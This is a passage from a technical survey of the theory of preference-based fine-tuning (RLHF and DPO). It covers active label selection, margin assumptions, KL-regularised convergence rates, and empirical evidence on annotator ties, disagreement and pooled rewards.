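That comparison does not show whether choosing the questions carefully was any better than just asking fewer. An earlier version of the paper, by Ji, He and Gu (2024), contains a relevant control. They fine-tuned Zephyr-Beta with a method that needs less computation and trains a small number of added parameters, and averaged the scores from six tests.

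| Method | Labels | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selective asking without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Stopping DPO early did slightly better than selective asking and used fewer labels. In this experiment, labels could be saved because the remaining ones would have improved DPO little, and the query rule made no visible contribution to the saving.

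The six tests in the 2024 version also included Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). ADPO scored below DPO on all three, and the published version doesn't report these results. The loss on mathematics became severe when ADPO asked fewer questions. With 16,000 labels, it scored 20.4 on GSM8K, compared with 29.7 for DPO and 27.9 before preference training. Ji and colleagues attributed the weaker results to overfitting or unstable training. The published experiments trained all the parameters, so the same losses may not occur there.

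About 76% of the pseudo-labels in the published Zephyr-Beta experiment matched the stored labels. Since ADPO created a pseudo-label only when the model predicted at least a 79% chance of a match, the model was somewhat overconfident.

Other researchers have tried to bring theory closer to practice. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a different method, also called ADPO, and proves that the error in its predicted log-odds is of order d/√n. The proof makes the same linearity assumption as Zhou and colleagues' analysis of DPO. *Active Reward Modeling* chooses comparisons using only the final linear layer of a deep reward model. *ActiveDPO* criticises earlier methods for relying on linear rewards and proposes a selection rule for nonlinear ones.

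### Linear rewards without a gap

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, assume linear rewards but no gap. At each step, their algorithm, APO, chooses both the prompt and the pair of responses to ask about, taking the combination with the highest uncertainty under a measure much like u(z). After T questions, for each prompt, it picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

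*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* measures regret on the worst prompt instead of averaging over prompts, and proves that the regret of its algorithm, APO, falls at the rate 1/√T. The later published version adds a lower bound of order d/√T, which APO matches apart from a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the slope of σ.

Reducing the worst-case regret to ε therefore takes about d²/ε² questions, the same expression as APPO's count with ε in place of Δ. If there is a gap Δ and APO's worst-case regret falls below it, the regret must be zero, because APO always picks the same response to a given prompt. As Ji and colleagues point out, a policy that picks at random between the best response and one that is worse by Δ has an average regret of Δ/2, which is below the gap but not zero. With a gap, APO would therefore also make no mistakes after about d²/Δ²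 questions, and the same questions still guarantee a small regret if there is no gap.

Das and colleagues also show how choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the better response and the worse one is (1, 0) on all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the odd one. Under the true weights, the better response leads by log(N − 1) in reward on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random questions, there is at least a 98% chance that the odd prompt never comes up and all the labels favour the better response. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on the first feature, so it ranks the worse response higher on the odd prompt and loses 9.2 in reward there. APO would ask about the odd prompt by its second question, because that prompt has the highest uncertainty after one comparison on an ordinary prompt.

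In this example, the regret of random sampling averages about 0.0009 over all 10,000 prompts. The failure looks serious only because the criterion is regret on the worst prompt. Random sampling is dangerous when rare prompts matter a great deal, as they might in medicine, but the example doesn't show that it does badly on average.

### A margin without linear rewards

A margin can also limit the number of questions when rewards aren't linear. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) studies a system that takes a sequence of actions, such as a robot learning to do a backflip. The system first explores without rewards, then asks a person whether particular actions were good or bad, instead of asking for comparisons.

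They assume bounded noise, meaning that for every action in every situation, the probability of the answer "good" differs from one half by more than some fixed Δ. If an expert is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3. APPO's margin concerns only the difference between the best response and the others.

Instead of linearity, they assume that the function giving the probability of "good" belongs to a known class with a small eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. It serves the same purpose as the number of directions in the argument for APPO. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the case on which functions that fit the existing data disagree most. After enough questions, the estimated probabilities are accurate enough to fall on the correct side of one half.

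For a task with H steps, the number of questions is of order H times the square of the class's complexity, treating Δ as a constant. It doesn't depend on how close to optimal the final policy has to be. For linear and logistic models the complexity is of order d, which gives d² again. The theorem also covers polynomials of bounded degree. Kong and Yang add that their method can work under a low-noise assumption, which permits borderline cases if they are rare, as the soft margin does.

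## Guarantees that need neither assumption

The bound that Luo and colleagues prove for neural networks holds without linear rewards or a margin, but it is too weak to be useful with thousands of inputs. There are stronger arguments for dropping both assumptions. A pessimistic method can work with any class of reward functions that isn't too large, as long as the data cover a good policy. And if developers maximise the KL-regularised objective, as they usually do in practice, near-ties add so little to the loss that it can fall faster than 1/√n without a margin.

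### Counting functions instead of features

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) studies comparisons of whole sequences of actions, such as responses that a language model writes token by token. The developer picks a class of candidate reward functions, for example all those a given neural network can represent. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, has four steps.

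1. Find the function in the class that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum.
3. For each policy, compute its average reward minus that of a reference policy, and find the lowest value that any of the remaining functions gives this difference.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

This method uses the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, but its confidence set doesn't require features because step 2 uses only the likelihood. The reference policy serves the same purpose as their vector v.

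For a class of N functions, log N replaces the number of features d in the error bound. As in Kang's proof, a function whose predicted reward differences have a mean squared error of e² over the compared pairs fits the labels as well as the true function with probability at most about exp(−cne²), where c depends on the slope of σ. Summing over all N functions gives N·exp(−cne²), which is below δ once e² exceeds log(N/δ)/(cn). So with high probability, every function that remains after step 2 has a squared error of order log(N/δ)/n at most, compared with d/n for linear rewards.

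Most useful classes are infinite, so Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead of functions. A bracket is a pair of lower and upper limits on the preference probabilities, at most 1/n apart. N is then the number of brackets needed for every function in the class to lie within at least one. With d linear features, log N is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the general theorem gives nearly the same guarantee as the linear one.

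If the class is a list of a million reward functions, log N is only 14, even if each function is a large neural network. Training a network's weights makes log N much larger. With p weights stored in 16 bits each, there are up to 2^(16p) functions, and log N is about 11p. This is about 45,000 if only a final layer of 4,096 weights is trained, and 78 billion if all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model are trained. The count is crude because many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, but a useful bound for the full network would need a much smaller count.

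### Coverage without features

To extend the guarantee from the compared pairs to a policy, Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient C. The developer has in mind a comparison policy, which is any policy they would be happy to match. For each reward function in the class, take its error in the average reward difference between the comparison policy and the reference policy, and divide by its root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

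average reward lost relative to the comparison policy ≤ constant × C · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ. The proof repeats the earlier argument for pessimism, except that C times the error on the data now limits how far the method can undervalue the comparison policy.

For linear rewards, C is no larger than the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues when v is the reference policy's average feature vector. C is zero if the comparison policy is the reference policy. Therefore, if a developer uses the distribution of responses in the dataset as the reference, the resulting policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least as good on average as the data.

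Coverage can be much harder to achieve without linearity. In the example with correctness and brevity, suppose labellers compare only A and B, which differ by 0.5 in brevity. The developer wants to choose between two responses to a new prompt that differ only in brevity, by 1. With linear rewards, any error in the reward difference between A and B doubles for the new pair, so C is 2. If the class contains every bounded function of the prompt and response, some function gives the correct reward difference for A and B but the wrong one for the new pair, so C is infinite. A more flexible class needs some other structure to relate new prompts to old ones.

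When the class contains every function and the reference is the data distribution, the only general guarantee comes from the data including the comparison policy's responses often enough. C is then at most √R, where R is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparison policy and its probability in the data. This ratio multiplies across tokens, so if the comparison policy picks each of 100 tokens with twice the probability that token has in the data, R is 2^100, about 10^30.

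Zhan and colleagues prove that for some problems with a small ratio at each step, no method's regret tends to zero, however many comparisons it has, because people judge only whole sequences. When people compare single actions by their long-run value, the researchers can use a milder coverage condition and pick the action with the highest estimate, but they assume a soft margin for that result.

### What the general theorem still requires

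The true reward function has to belong to the class, an assumption called realizability. Enlarging the class makes this more plausible but increases N. Step 4 searches over all policies and, for each one, over all the remaining reward functions. Zhan and colleagues describe this step as computationally hard in general and propose a practical version that turns the constraint in step 2 into a penalty.

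Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a developer can't calculate such bounds, because the coefficient C depends on the unknown true reward and the size of a neural network's function class is often unknown. They instead bound the error in a nonlinear model's parameters. Their bound shrinks at the rate √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters, without the extra non-vanishing term in the nonlinear analysis by Zhu and colleagues. They also derive a version that uses the learned parameters in place of the true ones.

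This approach has its own coverage condition. Each comparison gives a gradient of the reward difference with respect to the parameters, and these gradients must vary in every direction. Since n gradients can span at most n directions, the condition fails whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. A model with seven billion parameters, all of them trained, would need at least seven billion comparisons. Chen and colleagues also assume realizability and smooth rewards.

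### How a KL penalty changes the loss

The general theorem still has a rate of 1/√n. To do better without a gap, researchers change the measure of failure. They use the KL-regularised objective, whose penalty has strength β, and write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. For one prompt, a policy π that gives response y the probability π(y) scores

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀),

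where π₀ is the reference model. The policy with the highest score is

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(ηr(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy favours better responses without ruling out the others. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/η)·[log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z].

Substituting this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π\*).

The divergence is zero when π = π\*, so the highest possible score is (1/η)·log Z. The loss of any other policy is therefore exactly

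J(π\*) − J(π) = KL(π‖π\*)/η.

Now suppose the developer computes the policy from an estimated reward with error e(y). The learned policy is π\* with each probability multiplied by e^(η·e(y)) and the total rescaled to 1. When the errors are small, the divergence between two such policies is about η²/2 times the variance of e(y) across responses, so

loss ≈ (η/2) × variance of the reward error.

Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The formula contains a variance, so adding the same error to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. This suits comparison data, which only provide information about differences in reward between responses.

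Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version for errors of any size. The loss is at most η times the squared error, averaged over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some reward function between the true one and the estimate. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the error instead of its square, and so obtained the same rates as for problems without a penalty.

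### An example with two responses

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two responses. The better one has a reward 0.1 higher, but the developer estimates the gap as −0.1. Picking the response with the higher estimate loses 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the loss is 0.1 × tanh(0.05η), where the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) rises from 0 towards 1 as η grows.

| η | Optimal policy picks the better response | Learned policy picks the better response | Regularised loss | Reward the optimal policy gives up |
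|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.046 | 0.0269 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.100 | 0.000005 |

With η = 1, the learned policy ranks the options in the wrong order but loses only a twentieth as much as the greedy choice. The penalty keeps policies close to an even split, so reversing the preference changes little. With η = 100, the penalty is too weak to keep the policy near an even split, and the advantage over the greedy choice disappears.

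The last column compares the optimal policy with one that always picks the better response. For η = 1, even the optimal policy falls short by 0.0475 on average, so the regularised loss is small partly because the standard of comparison is lower.

The example also shows why Kang's exponential rate doesn't extend to this objective. If the true gap is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3, the greedy choice loses nothing, but the regularised loss at η = 10 is 0.017. With the penalty, small estimation errors cause little loss whether or not there is a margin, but they still cause some.

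### Faster rates without a gap

Since the squared reward error is of order (log N)/n, the regularised loss should be of order η(log N)/n if the data cover the right responses. Zhao and colleagues achieve this rate for comparisons by collecting labels in two stages. Labellers first compare responses from the reference model, and the developer fits a reward function and computes the corresponding policy. Labellers then compare responses from that policy, and the developer refits the reward function to all the data.

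The first stage has to make the reward error at most 1/η for every response. The probabilities under the intermediate and final policies then differ by at most a constant factor, so data from the intermediate policy cover the final one. To bring the loss down to ε, the two stages need about

η²D² comparisons and η/ε comparisons,

each multiplied by log N and by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The coverage measure D² is the largest squared error at any response divided by the average squared error on the reference model's responses, ignoring errors shared by all responses to a prompt.

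Earlier bounds multiplied a coverage term by 1/ε². Here coverage affects only the first stage, whose size depends on ε only through log N. That stage can still be large, because D² is of order d at best with linear rewards. For d = 4,096 and η = 10, the first stage takes about 410,000 comparisons before the other factors, while the second takes 10,000 for ε = 0.001.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage condition by letting the system explore. Like APPO, their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of poorly understood responses. The loss in each round is at most 4η times the average squared bonus. Over T rounds, the squared bonuses add up to an amount that the eluder dimension limits, which gives

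total regularised loss: of order η · log(NT/δ) · (eluder dimension).

In the analysis of APPO, by contrast, the loss in each round depended on the uncertainty itself, so without a gap the total regret would grow like √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a true gap, it would stop growing. Here the loss depends on the square of the uncertainty, so regret grows only like log T even without a gap. Increasing T from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32.

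This analysis assumes that the system receives a noisy score for each response instead of a comparison between responses, though Zhao and colleagues expect it to extend easily to comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves a similar bound for comparisons and for a wider family of penalties.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that KL regularisation helps explain why developers can improve language models with only tens of thousands of examples. The theory is consistent with this, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models have already learned a great deal before preference training.

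### Dispensing with pessimism and optimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the developer doesn't need confidence sets or bonuses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference model. With η = 1, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely. Data that cover the reference model's responses therefore cover every policy the developer might obtain.

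This makes the algorithm simple. The developer fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that is optimal for the estimate. ("Greedy" here means taking the estimate at face value, not always picking the top response.) For a fixed dataset under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is at most ε once the number of comparisons reaches

6η · e^(2η+1) · (coverage of the reference model) · log(N/δ)/ε.

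If the labelled responses come from the reference model, the coverage factor is 1. This arrangement is realistic and avoids the search over policies that makes FREEHAND impractical.

The drawback is that the factor 6η · e^(2η+1) grows exponentially with η, from about 120 at η = 1 to about 79 billion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues compared their greedy method with optimistic ones in simulations with six responses. Regret grew at a similar rate for both, but was slightly higher for the greedy method. The simulations all used η = 1, so they don't show what happens when η is large and the penalty is weak.

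### Why the advantage fades as the penalty weakens

Part of the dependence on η is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that, for η above 4 and small ε, every method needs at least on the order of

(log N) × the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε²

comparisons on some problem. For ε = 0.001, and leaving out log N, this is 10,000 when η = 10 and 100,000 when η = 100. From η = 1,000 upwards it is a million, the same as without a penalty.

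The formula for the loss explains how this fits with the 1/√n lower bound for ordinary regret. Suppose the best response has probability p under the reference model. A policy that always picks it pays a penalty of log(1/p)/η, so the optimal regularised score can't be lower than the best reward by more than this. Hence, for the learned policy,

ordinary regret ≤ regularised loss + log(1/p)/η.

η must be at least log(1/p)/ε to bring the right-hand side down to ε. The η/ε comparisons then become log(1/p)/ε², which is the slow rate again. A developer gets the fast rate only by keeping the penalty fixed as the amount of data grows.

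Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that training without one can damage abilities the model already has, such as mathematical reasoning. If staying close to the reference model is part of the goal, the regularised loss is the right measure and these theorems apply directly. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward model, developers would want to relax it as the reward model improves, and would then lose the advantage.

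The theorems also require realizability and exact optimisation. The two-stage analysis assumes the developer can find the best-fitting reward function and then the exact optimal policy for it. Zhao and colleagues add that their assumption of bounded rewards doesn't carry over to DPO, where the rewards implied by the language model have no bound. Researchers have begun to study the case where realizability fails, as in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026).

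### Preferences without a scalar reward

The results so far assume that each response has a reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Wu and colleagues also prove a result that allows cycles. They replace the class of reward functions with a class of functions that give the probability of preferring one response to another. The loss still falls at the rate 1/n, but the constant is much larger. For η = 1, the factor of 120 becomes about 95,000.

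Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a more specific model. Each response has a known feature vector φ of length d, and people prefer y to y′ with probability

μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where μ is a known increasing function such as σ. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the two preference probabilities sum to 1.

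With two features, let responses A, B and C have unit feature vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, and let Θ have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The expression inside μ is then 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A. If μ is σ, people prefer the first response in each pair 70% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The model includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards as a special case if we add a feature that always equals 1. It drops the scalar reward but still relies on a known, fixed feature map.

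When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the goal becomes a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average once the penalties are counted. If the reference model in the example gives the three responses equal probability, the equilibrium policy picks each a third of the time. The loss X of a policy is how far below one half it scores against its strongest opponent.

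Lee and colleagues prove that X is quadratic in the error in Θ. Roughly, the argument has three steps.

1. Because of skew symmetry, errors in Θ cancel when a policy plays against itself. They matter only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the policy, so X is at most about error × distance, plus a term in the squared error.
2. The penalty curves upwards, so an opponent that is far from the policy must gain a lot by moving there. This limits the distance to about √(ηX).
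3. Combining these gives X ≤ error × √(ηX), apart from the squared term, and hence X is at most of order η × error².

The second step works for any strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so the fast rates don't depend on the exact formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

To turn this into a bound on regret, Lee and colleagues need the features of the available responses to be sufficiently diverse. A positive number C_min measures this diversity. When the system uses the estimated equilibrium directly, total regret over T rounds is of order

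η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min,

apart from further logarithmic factors. No gap appears, but d⁴ is 10,000 for ten features and about 280 trillion for 4,096. For high-dimensional problems they analyse a method that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound depends on the rank of Θ instead of explicitly on d, but it grows like √T and has C_min² in the denominator.

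## Do real preferences have a margin?

Regret can fall quickly without a margin if developers maximise the KL-regularised objective. But Chen and Tan's proof of an exponential rate, and Ji and colleagues' proof that APPO asks only a finite number of questions, still depend on a positive gap. A language model can answer a prompt in an enormous number of ways. If a good answer has ten places where either of two words would do, it has 1,024 versions that are almost equally good. It is hard to believe that one of them is always best by at least some fixed amount.

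Exact ties would be less of a problem than near-ties, because APPO's guarantee allows several responses to tie for best. But if the best response beats another by only 0.001, the smallest gap is at most 0.001.

### How the lead shrinks as responses multiply

Suppose the rewards of N responses are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The N rewards cut this interval into N + 1 pieces, which by symmetry have the same expected length. One of these pieces is the gap Δ between the best and second-best rewards, so the expected gap is 1/(N + 1). The number of comparisons needed to separate the top two responses grows as 1/Δ², and therefore roughly as N².

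| Responses | Expected lead | Share of prompts with a lead below 0.01 | Comparisons of the top two for a 0.1% chance of error, at the expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% | 1,400 |
| 16 | 0.059 | 15% | 16,000 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 47% | 230,000 |

The expected lead is also too generous a test, because the uniform margin condition concerns the worst prompt. A lead exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^N. On M independent prompts, all the leads exceed t with probability (1 − t)^(NM), so the expected smallest lead is 1/(NM + 1). With four responses per prompt and 1,000 prompts, that is 0.00025. Separating a pair that close with the same reliability would take nearly 900 million comparisons. As the number of prompts grows, the smallest lead tends to zero, even if each prompt has only a few responses.

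The soft margin condition holds in this model with k = 1 and c = N, because the share of prompts with a lead of at most t is 1 − (1 − t)^N, which is never more than N·t.

The N² growth depends on the uniform distribution, which caps how good a response can be. If rewards instead follow a normal distribution, which has no such cap, the expected lead falls only from 0.73 standard deviations with 4 responses to about 0.38 with 64, and the number of comparisons rises less than fourfold. But tiny leads still occur on some prompts, so a uniform margin fails here too.

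Assuming independent draws is itself generous, since language models often produce near-copies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

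Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. That weakens the claim that models lack variety, but it matters little here, because two responses can be nearly tied whatever the cause of their similarity. A more relevant doubt is that two texts with similar meanings can still differ in a detail that people care about, and testing this requires data on people's choices.

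### Noise in one person's choices

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again. The Bradley–Terry model already includes this kind of noise, and measuring how often people change their choices shows roughly how large the reward gaps are.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 51 (68%). If every pair had the same gap and the two judgements were independent, this would imply a choice probability of 0.8 (since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) and a gap of 1.4.

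| Original judgement | Same response preferred again | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 1.7 |

These gaps are substantial, but they are averages and could hide many small ones. The sample is also small, and 17 out of 29 is consistent with chance. The pairs were not typical either, because the researchers generated 100 for each participant and kept the 15 whose responses a language model judged to differ most in their use of personal information. Even so, participants called 148 of the 821 usable pairs (18%) about the same.

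### Disagreement between people

When two people disagree, either they want different things, or they have the same tastes and one of them happened to pick the option that both were less likely to pick. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from each cause.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but excluded pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The table also gives Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

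| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted κ | 0.268 | 0.389 |

People with identical tastes can still disagree by chance, so the share of diverging pairs does not by itself show that tastes differ. If four such people each independently chose the better response with probability 0.8, they would fail to agree unanimously 59% of the time. Chance is a harder explanation to defend when there are strong preferences on both sides.

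Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one disputed pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. The researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the cases and agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6), but the results support their conclusion that most disagreement reflects taste rather than carelessness.

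In other tasks, people disagree mainly about whether the options differ. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same judgement only 44% of the time, but they directly contradicted each other only 10% of the time, so in most mismatches one person saw a tie. These mismatches look more like near-ties than opposing tastes.

More labels per pair would help distinguish these cases. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, and annotators split almost evenly on some pairs. But a 13–12 split is compatible with a gap anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8, so 25 labels are too few to confirm a near-tie.

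### Agreement after filtering

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets after filtering. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to compare the responses in each HelpSteer2 pair. κ rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three were far apart. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a κ of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, also after removing outlying judgements and pairs with large disagreements.

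Filtering makes gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which three independent labellers agree, a stricter rule than HelpSteer's. If each labeller prefers the better response with probability p, the odds that three unanimous labellers prefer it are p³ to (1 − p)³. The log odds are three times those for one labeller, so a gap of 0.5 looks like a gap of 1.5.

This may be a sensible way to train a reward model, but the margin condition applies to the prompts users send, including the kind the filter removes.

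### Ties and strength of preference

If real preferences had a wide margin, people who are allowed to declare a tie should rarely do so. *DIAL* (2026) gives the labels in three collections of human judgements. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 participants talked with 28 models.

| Judgements | Number | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 7,738 | 11%, plus 19% "both bad" |
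| MT-Bench | 1,199 | 30% |
| PandaLM | 945 | 11% |
| HUMAINE, overall winner | 23,404 participants | 10% |
| HUMAINE, trust, ethics and safety | 23,404 participants | 65% |

*TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4% of samples in a Chatbot Arena dataset were ties. This is close to the sum of the two Arena figures in the table, so it probably includes the "both bad" votes. The Arena votes concern models from around 2023, which varied widely in quality. But the site pairs similar models more often than random matching would (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024), which probably raises the share of ties.

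HUMAINE found that ties were rare for the overall winner but common for trust, ethics and safety, which suggests that how often people report a tie depends heavily on what they are asked. Its figures concern whole conversations, so they don't directly measure gaps between responses to one prompt.

A tie also doesn't prove that the gap is zero, because people may ignore small differences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators had no option to call two valid responses equal. Their judgements still averaged to roughly zero on 22% of pairs, and to only a slight preference on another 33%.

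In HelpSteer3, the most common averages for general, science and coding tasks were near "better" in one direction or the other, while the peak for multilingual tasks was at zero, as in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three kinds of task, may have trained them to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from the ShareGPT collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation seems enough, because HelpSteer2 and the coding part of HelpSteer3 both used Scale AI annotators and ShareGPT prompts, yet only HelpSteer2 had its peak at zero.

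The strength labels do contain information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator and looking at pairs on which the others agreed. The stronger their preference, the more often the held-out annotator chose the same response. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the steps between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" equal, so one can't read the labels as Bradley–Terry gaps.

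Coarse scales can also create an apparent margin by hiding gaps smaller than one step. This weakens the support that Ji and colleagues draw from the half-point minimum difference in UltraFeedback. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal on a five-point scale.

### How pooling shrinks the gap

Reward models usually learn a single reward from everyone's choices. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is +4 for half the annotators and −2 for the other half. The first group chooses the first response with probability σ(4) = 0.98 and the second group with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The pooled probability is 0.55, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, although the average gap is 1.

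The pooled gap is small because the probability can't rise above 1, however strongly the first group feels. When everyone has a gap of 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 65 comparisons reduce the chance of a wrong majority vote to at most 0.1%. The same guarantee takes about 1,350 comparisons in the pooled case.

Pooling can even reverse the order. If 40% of annotators have a gap of +4 and 60% have a gap of −2, the average gap is +0.4, but the pooled probability is 0.46 and the fitted gap is −0.14. More data would only make the developer more certain of the response with the lower average reward. (Whether average reward is the right goal is a separate question, since it assumes we can compare how strongly different people feel.)

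The pooled choices may not fit any single reward. Suppose one group prefers A to B and B to C by a reward gap of 4 each, and an equally large second group has gaps of −2 for both pairs. The pooled log odds are 0.20 for A over B and for B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for A over C would be the sum of these, which is 0.41 when computed from the unrounded values, but the pooled choices give 0.04.

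*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies how much this kind of disagreement lowers average utility. It uses a measure called distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the policy RLHF produces. Earlier work showed that distortion can grow exponentially with β, the Bradley–Terry parameter that sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those of the reference model. Without the mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant. So pooling can shrink the gap without disastrously lowering average utility.

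A trained reward model may give confident scores even to pairs on which people are nearly split. Developers often replace the labels for a pair with the majority's choice, so a 55–45 split can become a clear win. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on MultiPref. On pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 84%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%. Confident scores from a reward model are therefore poor evidence that people's preferences have a margin.

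### Near-ties cost little reward

By the definition of regret, choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses loses almost no reward, so defenders of the margin assumption can reply that small gaps do little harm. This argument supports guarantees that tolerate small losses, such as the 1/√n bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues, and the version of APPO's guarantee that replaces the gap with a tolerance ε. It doesn't justify APPO's fixed limit on cumulative regret or the exponential rates, which need a true gap.

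The reply also supports soft-margin bounds, such as the one Luo and colleagues prove, but these help less as the number of responses, N, grows. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the earlier bound on regret, c·(2e)^(k+1), becomes N(2e)² in the uniform model. This improves on the simple bound of 2e only when e is below 1/(2N), which is 0.125 for 4 responses and 0.008 for 64. With linear rewards and good coverage, e shrinks as 1/√n after n comparisons, so once again the number of comparisons needed to reach that threshold grows as N², and for free text the soft margin may never help.

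Disagreement among users weakens the reply further. In the pooled example, a wrong choice appears to reduce reward by only 0.20. But if the system picks the first response, half the users lose 2, and if it picks the second, the other half lose 4.

A gap may also be small because labellers have missed an error. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard for labellers to detect. If few labellers notice a serious mistake in a medical answer, the labellers' choices will make that answer look nearly as good as a correct one. The small measured gap is then poor evidence of how much harm the mistake could do.

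### A margin among a few candidates

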